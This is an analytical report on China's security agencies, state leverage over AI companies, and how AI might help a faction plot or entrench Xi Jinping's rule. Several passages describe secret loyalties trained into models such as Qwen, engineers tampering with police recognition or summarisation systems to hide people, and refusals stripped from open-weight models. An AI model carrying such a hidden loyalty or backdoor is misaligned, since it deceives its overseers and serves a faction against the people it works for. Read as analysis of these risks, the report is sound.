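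Xi later accused Zhou, Bo and several others of "political conspiracy". Press reports also linked Zhou to Liang Ke, the head of Beijing's state security bureau, who disappeared from public view in 2014. The verdict did not mention a plot to seize power or any spying on leaders.

Sun Lijun rose through the police ministry's First Bureau, which investigates political threats, and became a vice-minister in 2018. The party's inspectors detained him in April 2020. When the party expelled him the next year, it accused him of forming cliques to control key departments and of privately keeping many secret documents. It later called his network the "Sun Lijun political clique". In 2022 a court gave him a suspended death sentence, to be commuted to life without parole, for bribery, manipulating the stock market and illegally possessing guns.

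| Official | What courts found | What the party alleged | What the press reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Lijun | Unapproved surveillance, bribery, defection, bending the law | Little beyond the criminal case | Tapped leaders, and Bo himself |
| Bo Xilai | Bribery, embezzlement, abuse of power | Political conspiracy | Had Hu's call monitored |
| Zhou Yongkang | Bribery, abuse of power, leaking secrets | Political conspiracy | Backed Bo; had allies in state security |
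| Sun Lijun | Bribery, stock manipulation, illegal guns | Led a political clique; hoarded secret papers | Nothing well sourced on spying against leaders |

The posts held by members of Sun's alleged clique are more informative than the bribes. Gong Daoan, who ran the Shanghai police, had earlier headed the police ministry's technical reconnaissance bureau, which handles electronic surveillance. Liu Yanping was the discipline commission's chief inspector inside the Ministry of State Security, responsible for policing misconduct there. If the party's account is right, the clique had surveillance expertise and reached into both ministries. But the party has an interest in making its purges look necessary, and it has published no evidence that the clique planned to take power.

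### Why the party divides surveillance

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that the Chinese Communist Party deliberately spreads surveillance across many agencies. He told the China Media Project that a single large secret police force, like East Germany's Stasi, could threaten the party that created it. China instead divides the work among two ministries, ordinary police stations and civilian informants, a system he calls "distributed surveillance".

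Pei estimates from local yearbooks that the police ministry's political units have only 60,000 to 100,000 officers, or one for every 14,000 to 23,000 people, whereas the Stasi had one full-time employee for every 165 people. These units direct ordinary police stations, which carry out most routine monitoring of people on watchlists. The Ministry of State Security concentrates on foreigners, ethnic minorities and people with foreign contacts.

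Neither ministry fully controls its local offices, because police and state security bureaus also answer to local party committees, which help to appoint their leaders. The state security bureau in Yichang reported in 1998 that it had supplied 31 pieces of information to higher authorities. Party committees used ten of them, the provincial state security agency used eight and the ministry in Beijing used one. A minister who wanted to hide a threat from the party would thus have to deal with local bureaus that also report to party officials.

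Pei's evidence for the division of labour is strong, though much of it dates from before 2014. His explanation of the motive is harder to prove, because dividing the work also saves money, and he notes that China's system is more economical than those of the Soviet bloc. Whatever the motive, the division would restrain an ambitious police chief.

This system's weak point is the body that coordinates the agencies. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei calls the political-legal commissions an innovation that the Soviet bloc lacked. Zhou Yongkang ran the central commission, which gave him influence over both the police and state security ministries. No head of that commission has sat on the Politburo Standing Committee since he retired in 2012.

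### Do merged platforms undo the division?

A platform that combined all the records could give one official the power that the system Pei describes is supposed to deny him. Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a RAND study, finds that this has not happened. AI platforms let the centre see more of what local agencies are doing, but the agencies remain separate, an approach the study calls "a workaround, not a restructuring". Mei also finds that the police ministry has the most extensive systems, so any move towards a single platform would probably favour the police over state security.

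Police data has been hard to merge even within one ministry. *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (NetAskari, 2025) describes how the "smart policing" programme that began in 2017 tried to consolidate data scattered among provincial bureaus. The Xinjiang app let officers record that a missing person "has left Xinjiang". Human Rights Watch points out that the platform would already have contained this information if it had been connected to platforms elsewhere. That evidence is from 2017, and the links may have improved since.

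Mei warns that local officials also have reasons to manipulate the information they send to their superiors. A county that reports every protest invites criticism from Beijing, so its police chief may prefer to leave some out. Such omissions limit what a plotter in Beijing could see and what the leadership would learn about a plotter in the provinces.

The evidence of rivalry between the two ministries is weaker. Their targets overlap, and Pei describes activists whose cases passed from the police to state security after they made foreign contacts. State security took over one woman's case after she returned from Taiwan in 2011. Such handovers could cause resentment, but they also show that the two services can cooperate. Public sources do not show either ministry refusing to give the other data.

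The party also has not published rules on who may look up a Politburo member. A full profile in Xinjiang requires approval, which suggests that sensitive searches go through a superior. Wang's forged approvals show that this offers little protection when the superior is the culprit. The party has long treated spying on its leaders as a grave offence. In 1965 it removed Yang Shangkun, who ran its General Office, partly over accusations that he had bugged Mao. The party may therefore keep leaders' records out of ordinary police searches, but this is an inference.

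Centralisation would also create a technical risk. Mei finds that AI platforms introduce single points of failure. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that AI is getting better at finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, according to Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). He was writing about foreign adversaries, but a faction with good hackers could exploit the same flaws, and would gain far more from breaking into one national platform than into a single city's system.

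### What a security chief could and could not do

Traditional surveillance of important people requires many staff. Pei describes teams of five assigned to watch one target at sensitive times. Watching 20 senior leaders that way would take 100 people, and if each had an independent 1% chance of exposing the operation, the chance of exposure would be about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If three analysts with good software could do the same work, it would be about 3%. Apart from Pei's team size, these numbers are invented, but they show why automation would help a plotter more with surveillance than with making an arrest, which takes few people anyway.

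The chief could also protect himself by having alerts about his allies deleted, or by having the software adjusted so that their meetings never triggered one. Other agencies might still catch him through their own records, which is the main practical benefit of keeping the two ministries' systems separate. A shared platform would remove those independent records.

Senior leaders are harder to watch than dissidents. Devices on Hu's phone line detected the Chongqing wiretap, and Ansfield and Johnson reported that officials often passed on important information only in person or in writing. The Central Guard Bureau, which protects the leadership, belongs to neither ministry. A police or security chief could use Beijing's street cameras to track leaders' cars, but he would probably learn little from them about what happened inside the Zhongnanhai leadership compound.

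A police minister's larger problem is that he commands neither the army nor the People's Armed Police. He could arrest a rival at home if the guards let him in, but he could not hold Beijing against those forces.

The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the party's internal investigator, also watches the police chief. It can detain officials without a court order, and it brought down both Zhou and Sun. But Chinese law requires its investigators to have other agencies do their wiretapping, in practice probably the police or state security, so a police chief might learn that he was under suspicion. Investigators can reduce that risk by using state security, unless someone like Liu Yanping has connected the two ministries' networks.

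Xi has also chosen both ministers carefully. In 2022 he made Wang Xiaohong, a police officer he knew from his years in Fujian, minister of public security. Chen, who became state security minister the same year, had worked under him in Zhejiang. Both owe their careers to Xi, so they would risk everything by turning against him while he is healthy.

After Xi's death, the security chiefs would no longer owe loyalty to anyone in particular. One of them still could not take power alone, but he would be a valuable partner for whoever controlled the guards or had the army's support. He could track their rivals and hide their meetings from everyone else. In return he might ask for a seat on the Standing Committee, as Zhou once had.

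## State-directed AI firms in China

A security chief who wanted to watch his rivals would depend on software that companies write. Private companies build China's strongest AI models, and the state controls or partly owns several of the firms that equip the police. The Communist Party can put pressure on all of them. In 2020, the authorities suspended Ant Group's stock market listing ten days after Jack Ma, its founder and the country's best-known entrepreneur, criticized financial regulators. A Chinese founder therefore has even less chance than an American one of taking power through his company's models. The party would find it harder to notice a firm working for one of its own factions, or engineers who made police software secretly serve a particular person or group.

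### Who owns the firms

In a state-controlled firm, a government body is the main shareholder and the party chooses the top managers. In a state-invested firm, government funds or state companies hold a minority stake and the founder usually stays in charge.

| Firm | Ownership | Part in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | State-controlled, through the defence electronics group CETC | Cameras and video analysis for police |
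| iFlytek | State-invested; China Mobile holds about a tenth | Speech recognition and language models |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | State-invested; listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | GLM models |
| DeepSeek | State-invested since 2026; controlled by its founder | DeepSeek models |
| Moonshot AI | Mostly private investors, including Alibaba | Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Private; listed in New York and Hong Kong | Qwen models and cloud computing |
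| Huawei | Private; says its employees own it | AI chips and cloud systems |

Some of these labels are disputable. Some scholars doubt that Huawei's employees really own the company, because a trade union committee holds nearly all its shares on their behalf and Chinese unions answer to a party-led federation.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, held nearly 90% of the company before it first took outside money in June 2026. Most investors had to join a partnership that he manages and got no votes. The state's AI investment fund, however, invested directly and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. The fund put in about $150 million, far less than it had once planned, Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports. At a valuation of $50 billion, that would buy about 0.3% of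 the company. In October, some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a second round of nearly $16 billion (The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*).

### About half a year behind

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to the research group Epoch AI. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. CAISI also judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

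Results on hacking tests vary more. In early July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed as well as an Anthropic model released only four months earlier. About two weeks later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a joint British and American government test, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

By November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warns that the gap could grow to nine months. Moonshot's own, more favorable figures put K3.1 Pro within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of command-line work, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, though companies choose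 which test results they publish.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese models trail American ones by about two months more than release dates suggest, because American laboratories hold back their best models for longer. It also estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models, partly because the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power.

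For a plotter in Beijing, the gap between Chinese and American models matters less than the gaps among Chinese firms' models, because his opponents would mostly be using Chinese models too. No firm has kept a lead for long. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best openly published model in June, but Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken it by November. A faction with secret access to an American model might gain more than one that captured a Chinese laboratory. But ChinaTalk describes a grey market that already resells access to Claude, and some resellers also sell their customers' prompts, which could expose a plot.

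### Six means of control

The party's constitution requires a party organisation in any workplace with three or more full members. In a state-controlled firm such as Hikvision, the party committee considers major decisions before the board does, and its secretary is usually also the chairman. A committee in a private firm has no such power, and instead organises members and passes on policy. It would help against a plot mainly by providing information, since an engineer who belongs to the party can report to somebody outside management.

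The Chinese state also holds small stakes with special rights, often called golden shares, in some technology firms. In 2021 a fund linked to the internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors, which a 1% shareholder could not normally do. Another state investor took 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. The reported purpose was mainly to supervise news and video. A state fund's stake in DeepSeek looks similar, but there is no public evidence that it carries a veto or a board seat.

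Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The duty covers requests from state security, police intelligence and military intelligence. Lawyers hired by Huawei argued that the law does not let officials order a company to plant back doors. The phrase "in accordance with the law" in Article 7 gives this argument some support, but a company that wanted to refuse an order could not take its case to an independent court.

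Registration lets the state check models before the public uses them. Since August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. The assessment checks for forbidden content, such as calls to overthrow the state. It would probably miss a narrow loyalty like the one Lamerton and Roger built. The rules also exempt models that a company uses only internally, so they leave much the same gap as the American scheme for reviewing models before release.

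The state owns a lot of computing capacity through telecoms companies and local AI computing centres, and it can tell firms which foreign chips to avoid. Alibaba and ByteDance have large data centres of their own, but Moonshot rents computing power abroad. Since 19 November, American rules have required Chinese companies to get a licence to use foreign data centres with advanced chips equivalent to more than 750 Nvidia H100s. Moonshot now plans to approach Chinese chipmakers as well as European data centres, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, which relays a Reuters report. The American rules may therefore make China's private laboratories more dependent on Beijing.

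Some leading AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now need official approval to go abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose people for their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer. In September, Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children also needed permission. The stated aim is to prevent technology leaks, but the limits also keep founders and engineers within reach of the security agencies.

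### Ten days to stop Ant Group

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, told a finance conference in Shanghai that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were holding back innovation. He controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company that was about to raise at least $34 billion in what would have been the largest share offering in history. Four regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives on 2 November. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the offering, two days before trading was due to begin.

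Ma then disappeared from public view until January 2021. Regulators opened an antitrust case against Alibaba in December 2020 and fined it 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) in April 2021. In January 2023, Ant announced that Ma would give up control of the company, reducing his voting rights from more than 50% to about 6%. Alibaba and Ant kept operating throughout.

The regulators had ordinary reasons to worry about Ant, which arranged a very large volume of consumer loans and left banks with nearly all of the risk. But the timing, and press reports that Xi himself ordered the halt, suggest that Ma's speech also mattered. The case is strong evidence that the party can stop a founder quickly once it decides to. It is much weaker evidence that the party would quickly notice a secret plot, because Ma had criticised the regulators in public and his share sale needed official approval.

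### The laboratory route with a Chinese founder

If the founder of a leading Chinese laboratory tried to follow the American route, his first steps would be similar. He could automate research, keep a model for internal use without registering it, and have a secret loyalty trained into a later version. He would have less computing power than an American rival, and party members on his staff might report him, but neither obstacle would be certain to stop him.

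The route fails at its last step, control of armed force, as it does in the United States today. But a Chinese founder would probably have less time than an American one to wait for the army to deploy machines that obeyed his model. An American executive under suspicion has lawyers and independent courts, while the party's anti-corruption investigators in China can detain businesspeople for months without a court order if they suspect them of bribing officials.

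Forethought's argument that a state might depend on a laboratory too heavily to shut it down is also weaker in China. Ant's payment service kept working after Ma lost control of the company, and a laboratory might also keep running if the party detained its founder and put someone else in charge. If the army had downloaded the model, it could run its own copy without the laboratory. A hidden loyalty would remain in that copy. A founder in custody could not give the model orders, but an accomplice might, so the arrest would remove the danger only if investigators also found the loyalty. These are inferences from how the party has treated other companies, since no Chinese AI founder is known to have attempted anything like this.

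### When a firm serves a faction or a city

The party's controls work less well when the plotter is a party official. A private firm's party organisation usually answers to the local party committee. Local governments supply land, subsidies and often investment, and local police bureaus are important customers. Provincial internet regulators handle the first stage of model registration. If a city's leaders asked a firm to do something improper, most of the people the firm would normally report the request to would work for those leaders.

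In 2022 the Communist Party expelled Zhou Jiangyong, the former party chief of Hangzhou, where Alibaba, DeepSeek and Hikvision are based. The party accused him of colluding with capital and supporting its disorderly expansion, and in 2023 a court gave him a suspended death sentence for bribery. Nobody accused him of planning to seize power, but his case suggests that leaders in Beijing regard alliances between local officials and rich companies as a political danger.

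A firm could, for example, adapt a city's police software to hide protests from Beijing or to track visiting inspectors. That would protect local leaders but would not give them troops.

A faction in Beijing could do more damage. A state security official could cite Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, demand a firm's help and forbid it to tell anyone. The firm's managers could not safely check whether the party leadership had approved the request. They could go to prison for refusing a genuine order, but if they obeyed a plotter they might be punished with him. Most would probably comply. The party could reduce this risk by giving companies a second office to confirm sensitive requests with, but no public rule seems to provide one.

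### Loyalty built in by a supplier's staff

Engineers at a firm that serves the police could also act without their managers' knowledge. The simplest method, which needs no advanced AI, is for someone who maintains a face-matching system to make it ignore a few people. The police would notice only if they tested those faces. If a language model summarises intercepted messages, an engineer could train it to leave out one official's name. Lamerton and Roger gave Alibaba's Qwen models a secret loyalty without Alibaba's help, so a contractor who adapts a downloaded model for a police bureau could try the same.

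An engineer who changed one city's installation would affect only that city, while one who changed a supplier's standard software could reach hundreds of bureaus in the next update. The second change would also have to get past more colleagues and testers.

No public case shows company staff in China hiding or collecting material for a faction. But a leak in February 2024 showed how poorly one contractor protected its own secrets. Someone published internal files from i-Soon, a hacking company that worked for the police and state security, including chats in which employees complained about low pay. Employees in that position might take money from a faction, but they would still need a patron who could use what they hid or collected.

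Checking for such loyalties would mean testing the software with the names and faces of senior leaders and inspecting the supplier's training data. The party may resist the tests because someone would have to handle the records it wants to protect.

### Do open weights prevent exclusive access?

Most leading Chinese companies publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of their best models, so anyone can download and run them (80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*). A company that does this cannot keep the model to itself, and it cannot switch off or change the copies later. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks after the model became available as a paid service in late October 2026.

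However, the published model may not be the strongest one. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the published version solved 81% of the problems on one of the company's hacking tests, while an unrestricted version solved 90.5%. The precaution is reasonable and gives the company a small lead over the public. Alibaba has gone further by keeping its largest Qwen 4 model closed. This suggests that companies could stop publishing their models if they need the revenue or if Beijing decides that the models are too valuable to share.

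K3.1 Pro can be downloaded, but its files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, which is far too much for a home computer to run. Ministries, large companies and provincial governments could run it, so publishing the model gives access more to organisations that might resist a plot than to ordinary citizens.

Publishing a model's weights helps outsiders find faults. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and found that the model never refused to help build software exploits in ten tests. But Lamerton and Roger's most successful method for finding a secret loyalty was to screen the training data, which companies rarely publish with the weights.

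Open weights also help plotters directly. CAISI warns that anyone who runs a model on their own machines can remove its refusals. A faction could therefore download a model trained to reject unlawful orders and make it carry them out, without the consent of the company that built it.

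## How AI could entrench China's current leadership

Xi Jinping already controls the army, the police and the firms that supply them, while a faction that wanted to use AI against him would first have to gain control of it. Because he already holds power, he benefits if AI makes him harder to remove, by exposing disloyal officials sooner and reducing the number of people he depends on. AI in China therefore seems more likely to keep a ruler in place than to help someone replace him. This is an inference, and AI has so far helped rulers less than the theory suggests.

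How autocrats lose power supports the inference. From the end of the Second World War to the late 1980s, they most often fell to coups by insiders, the political scientist Steven Feldstein told the Human Rights Foundation. Protests and elections have mattered more since then. According to figures quoted in Kling's *1984 finally has arrived*, 44 authoritarian regimes fell between 2000 and 2017. Ten fell to protests and 19 lost power through elections, many of which followed mass protests. China's leader faces no competitive national election, so the main threats to him are insiders and protesters, and AI could help him monitor both.

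Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China has "hands down the clearest path" to AI-enabled totalitarianism. Anthropic sells AI to governments, as International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns Superintelligent AI Could Fuel a 'Totalitarian Nightmare'* points out.

### Loyal or competent subordinates

A ruler wants capable, loyal subordinates, but the most capable are often the most dangerous. Soldiers admire a general who wins battles, for example. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin showed in a 2011 model that a well-informed adviser is risky for a dictator because the adviser can tell which plots are likely to succeed. Weak dictators in particular therefore prefer mediocre subordinates, and the state makes worse decisions. Xi's purges may have had this effect, since the one general left beside him on the Central Military Commission has little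 experience commanding operations.

*The AI Autocrat* (Gunitsky and Schneier, 2026) argues that AI can help rulers partly by letting them monitor officials more closely. Software can notice that an official has begun spending more or meeting different people, and unlike a human informant, it has no career or grudges of its own. A ruler who expects to catch disloyalty early can risk appointing abler people.

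The other is to replace subordinates with machines. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign. Two years later Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian network RT, said that AI generated a growing number of its presenters. Such presenters will not protest as Ovsyannikova did. China's state news agency, Xinhua, introduced AI newsreaders in 2018, and in February 2025 a district of Shenzhen began using 70 "digital employees" built on DeepSeek's models for office work such as checking documents.

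These machines replace workers such as newsreaders, who can embarrass a ruler but not depose him. No government has automated the jobs of the generals, guards and security chiefs who could. AI monitoring is further along than this kind of automation, and China has tried it on its own officials.

### The Zero Trust experiment

The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the party's disciplinary bodies built a system called Zero Trust to watch public servants. Chen (2019), in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, reports that it could search more than 150 protected databases and map an official's family and friends. If an official's savings jumped, or a relative bought a car or bid for a government contract, the software estimated the chance that corruption explained it. If the chance exceeded a set threshold, it alerted the authorities. It could also use satellite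 images to help check whether an official had pocketed the money for a village road.

From 2012 to early 2019 the system caught 8,721 officials in the 30 counties and cities that used it. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. One researcher said the project had stayed small, in poor areas far from the centres of power, to avoid "large-scale resistance among bureaucrats".

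Officials resisted anyway. Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan province, switched the system off. In Ningxiang, also in Hunan, an inspector who still used it told Chen that his agency was under "enormous pressure". Some officials elsewhere objected that no law allowed a computer to read sensitive databases. The researchers saw little or no hope of extending the system to the whole country.

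The evidence that Zero Trust failed because it was too effective is weak. The count of 8,721 seems to come from people involved in the project, and nobody has published a comparison with similar counties that didn't use it. The system was also poor at explaining why it had flagged someone, so inspectors had to check its results themselves. Some local governments may have dropped it partly because it created extra work.

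The case shows that it matters who can turn a system off. Local governments were hosting software that investigated their own staff, and they could end the experiment. They would not be able to shut down a system run from Beijing, though it would still depend on data that local officials enter. In Xiushui county nobody wanted to hand over data, but a party inspector there said officials usually complied "with a bit of pressure".

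Corrupt officials are also easier to find than plotters, because corruption leaves traces in bank and property records, while a conspiracy may consist of a few conversations. A leader could still use an AI that detects corruption to find real grounds to charge people he distrusts, much as an American president could use tax returns.

The party has since returned to the idea. Xi called for better anti-corruption tools in January 2025, and two months later Kam (2025) described a campaign that used tools such as DeepSeek in *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*. In Zhejiang province, inspectors detained Feng Jiang, a state assets administrator, after AI flagged suspicious bidding for public projects, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. Software that checks tenders intrudes less on officials' lives than Zero Trust did, so officials may be less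 likely to resist it.

### What surveillance has done to unrest

The best-known measurement of AI's effect on protest in China is *AI-tocracy*, which Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman published in 2023. They combined 9,267 reported episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

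The four economists used the weather to test whether the purchases worked, because weather affects how much people protest but has nothing to do with policing. Weather that favours protest led to less unrest in places that had bought more facial recognition. Companies also produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning a government contract, which suggests that repression and the AI industry support each other.

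This is good evidence that cameras discouraged some protests, but it is of little use for judging threats to the leadership, since most Chinese protests concern local grievances. The protest counts also come from news reports, so the measured effect would be too large if the governments that bought cameras also became better at keeping protests out of the news.

Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) examines an earlier technology, the police network Golden Shield. He compared how counties changed after they adopted digital surveillance with how other counties changed over the same period. Surveillance led local governments to spend more on public security, arrest more political activists and provide fewer public goods. Xu argues that a ruler who cannot tell opponents from supporters has to keep everyone fairly content. Better information would make the ruler safer and ordinary citizens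 worse off, because he could identify and arrest his opponents and spend less on everyone else.

Later work is less favourable to rulers. Eddie Yang's paper on the "digital dictator's dilemma", whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), used an AI experiment and data on Chinese censorship. Frightened citizens hide what they think, so a model learns less from their posts. Yang found that AI censored less accurately where there had been more past censorship and repression, and that accuracy fell further in crises, when people stop hiding their views. More data did not easily fix this. Large language models may be less affected because they learn from text from around the world, but they still cannot learn from opinions people never write down.

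The China Dissent Monitor, a Freedom House project, has recorded rising dissent even as digital control has tightened, according to *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026). This is compatible with Beraja's result, because surveillance can prevent some protests while unpaid wages and a weak property market cause others. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent, and add that censoring a post can alert people that something has happened. The rise is evidence against total control, but it does not show that AI has failed to make Xi safer.

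### False alarms and false reassurance

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no improvement in AI can free rulers from a trade-off in predicting who is dangerous. A low threshold for flagging people catches innocent ones, who may become angry enough to protest, while a high threshold misses real opponents. In their example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will catch most of the ten but also flag thousands of innocent people.

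The table shows the calculation for that example and for two invented variations. In each row, the test catches 99% of real threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| Group scanned | Real threats | Real threats caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million citizens, one test | 10 | About 10 | About 10,000 |
| One million citizens, two independent tests | 10 | About 10 | About 100 |
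| 3,000 senior officials, one test | 3 | About 3 | About 30 |

The second row suggests that Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they call a perfect police state "mathematically out of reach". The number of false alarms depends on the error rate, which a second check can reduce sharply. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because the two checks would use much of the same data and make some of the same mistakes.

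The third row matters more for entrenchment. There are few senior officials, so a ruler could have all 33 suspects investigated without overloading the police or angering the public. The calibration problem is therefore much milder for a leader who fears his colleagues than for one who fears the whole population. Purging thirty loyal officials would still waste talent and give the survivors a reason to fear him.

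They also argue that once people learn what a system looks for, they leave their phones at home or switch to coded language, and a model trained on last month's behaviour becomes outdated. Local officials, who already have reasons to leave protests out of their reports, may also exaggerate threats when Beijing wants vigilance. Surveillance firms overstate how reliable their products are. A leader may then trust a dashboard that shows little unrest over a worried adviser. Citizens who pretend to be loyal also mislead him, and he may not discover their real opinions until they are in the streets.

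Anastasopoulos and Lian think that this produces sudden swings between harsh and loose control. Their main example is China's abrupt easing of pandemic restrictions on 7 December 2022, shortly after nationwide protests. But the restrictions were also damaging the economy, and the virus had become harder to contain. The health codes were mostly a rule-based permit system, so the episode is better evidence of the harm rigid rules can do than of errors in predictive AI.

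Their evidence from Iran suggests that a regime can survive even when its surveillance fails. Street cameras did not make women obey the dress code or prevent the uprising of January 2026. The regime survived because its forces were willing to shoot protesters, and they may have killed more than 30,000. Lian (2026) writes in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing", and the people who enforce a ruler's orders can shirk, disobey or defect. Better surveillance alone would not protect Xi if the army and the police stopped obeying him.

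### What citizens can do with the same technology

Feldstein and Joshi (2026) argue in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that AI also helps activists organise and expose corruption, even in closed political systems. They cite Hungary, where voters removed a powerful incumbent, and Nepal and Bangladesh, where young protesters forced leaders from office.

These examples are only partly reassuring about China. The protesters in Nepal and Bangladesh relied on smartphones and social media, which are older than the current wave of AI, and Hungary still held elections that the opposition could win. Chinese companies must build political censorship into the chatbots they offer the public. Citizens can download smaller open models and run them privately, but to reach other people they usually have to use networks the state monitors.

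The global trend in Feldstein and Joshi's own data also favours governments. The average country score on their scale of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They credit much of the rise to AI, though the scores alone cannot separate the effect of AI from other reasons governments became more repressive. Citizens' tools probably make it harder to keep a scandal secret, but that alone does not make it possible to remove a leader.

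### The engineers who keep the system running

A ruler who replaces thousands of informants and clerks with software still needs people to build, repair and retrain it. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes chose or killed them. Like the staff of a police software supplier, they could hide particular people from the system, and their work is too technical for the ruler to check.

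The engineers who run a leader's AI surveillance systems could betray him by doing very little. If a rival approached them during a crisis, they could let warnings arrive a few hours late or allow a recognition system to fail. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent an armed column towards Moscow in June 2023, President Vladimir Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening, but a future ruler might depend on a handful of programmers.

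Governments already treat technical staff as hard to replace. After many IT workers left Russia in 2022, the Kremlin offered the industry deferments from military service, tax exemptions and subsidised mortgages. China has instead restricted travel by leading AI staff. These policies could keep engineers available but do not make them loyal.

Engineers are still a weaker threat than the Roman guard because they have no weapons, but like a Chinese security chief, they would be useful partners for someone who did. Xi could also have separate teams analyse the same data, then compare their warnings. This would fit the party's habit of dividing surveillance among agencies, and China has enough AI companies to supply rival teams. The comparison would fail if the teams built on the same compromised model, or if someone altered the data before the teams received it.

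Automation might shrink the group further, since AI already does a growing share of the engineering at the leading American laboratories. A ruler with one trusted engineer and a capable AI would have fewer people to fear, but that engineer would be nearly impossible to supervise. If AI did all the maintenance, the ruler's safety would depend on the loyalties its original developers had built into it. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks China may be dangerously overconfident about its ability to control the technology, according to GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?*.

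### Can AI solve the problem of succession?

AI might make it safer for a ruler to name an heir. Dictators often avoid doing so because an heir attracts followers and has a reason to seize power before the ruler dies, which political scientists call the crown-prince problem. A ruler who could use AI to watch his heir closely might take the risk, and a known successor would make a power struggle after the ruler's death less likely.

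The protection that AI gives a ruler against his heir would weaken as the ruler ages. Engineers and security chiefs serve him partly because they expect him to reward or punish them later. As he grows old, they have more reason to please the heir, and they run the AI system that is supposed to keep the heir in check. A ruler who foresaw this might refuse to name a successor, as Xi has so far.

Aides could also use AI to hide a leader's incapacity, for example by releasing synthetic video of him giving a speech he was too ill to give. This might deceive the public for weeks, but it would be much less likely to deceive Politburo members who expected to meet him.

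To rule after his death, a leader would need machines that kept enforcing his instructions even when nobody alive wanted them to. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of Forethought raises the related possibility that AI systems might one day enforce agreements permanently, though she is not sure this will be technically feasible. At present, people could switch such a system off. They would lose that ability only if machines also guarded the data centres and kept the electricity running, which is far beyond anything China has.

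AI therefore seems to postpone the succession problem without removing it, and it may raise the stakes. Forethought argues that a ruler who could replace even his loyal supporters with AI would hold power more securely than anyone before him. Xi's successor might inherit part of that advantage, along with the existing surveillance system. Politburo members who expected this would have strong reasons to fight over who succeeds Xi, because the winner could be much harder to remove than Xi was when he took office.

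### Entrenchment without a coup in a democracy

In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar worries most about a democracy that still holds elections after they have stopped mattering. In her example, small groups within the American parties use biased AI systems, run by large technology companies, to help choose candidates. Few people have jobs, so candidates compete over who will pay voters the most. Many voters are content because they are growing richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

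Hadshar's scenario depends on AI doing most human work, because ordinary people would then lose much of the influence that strikes and taxes give them between elections. She would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI never improved beyond its level in December 2025, when she gave the interview.

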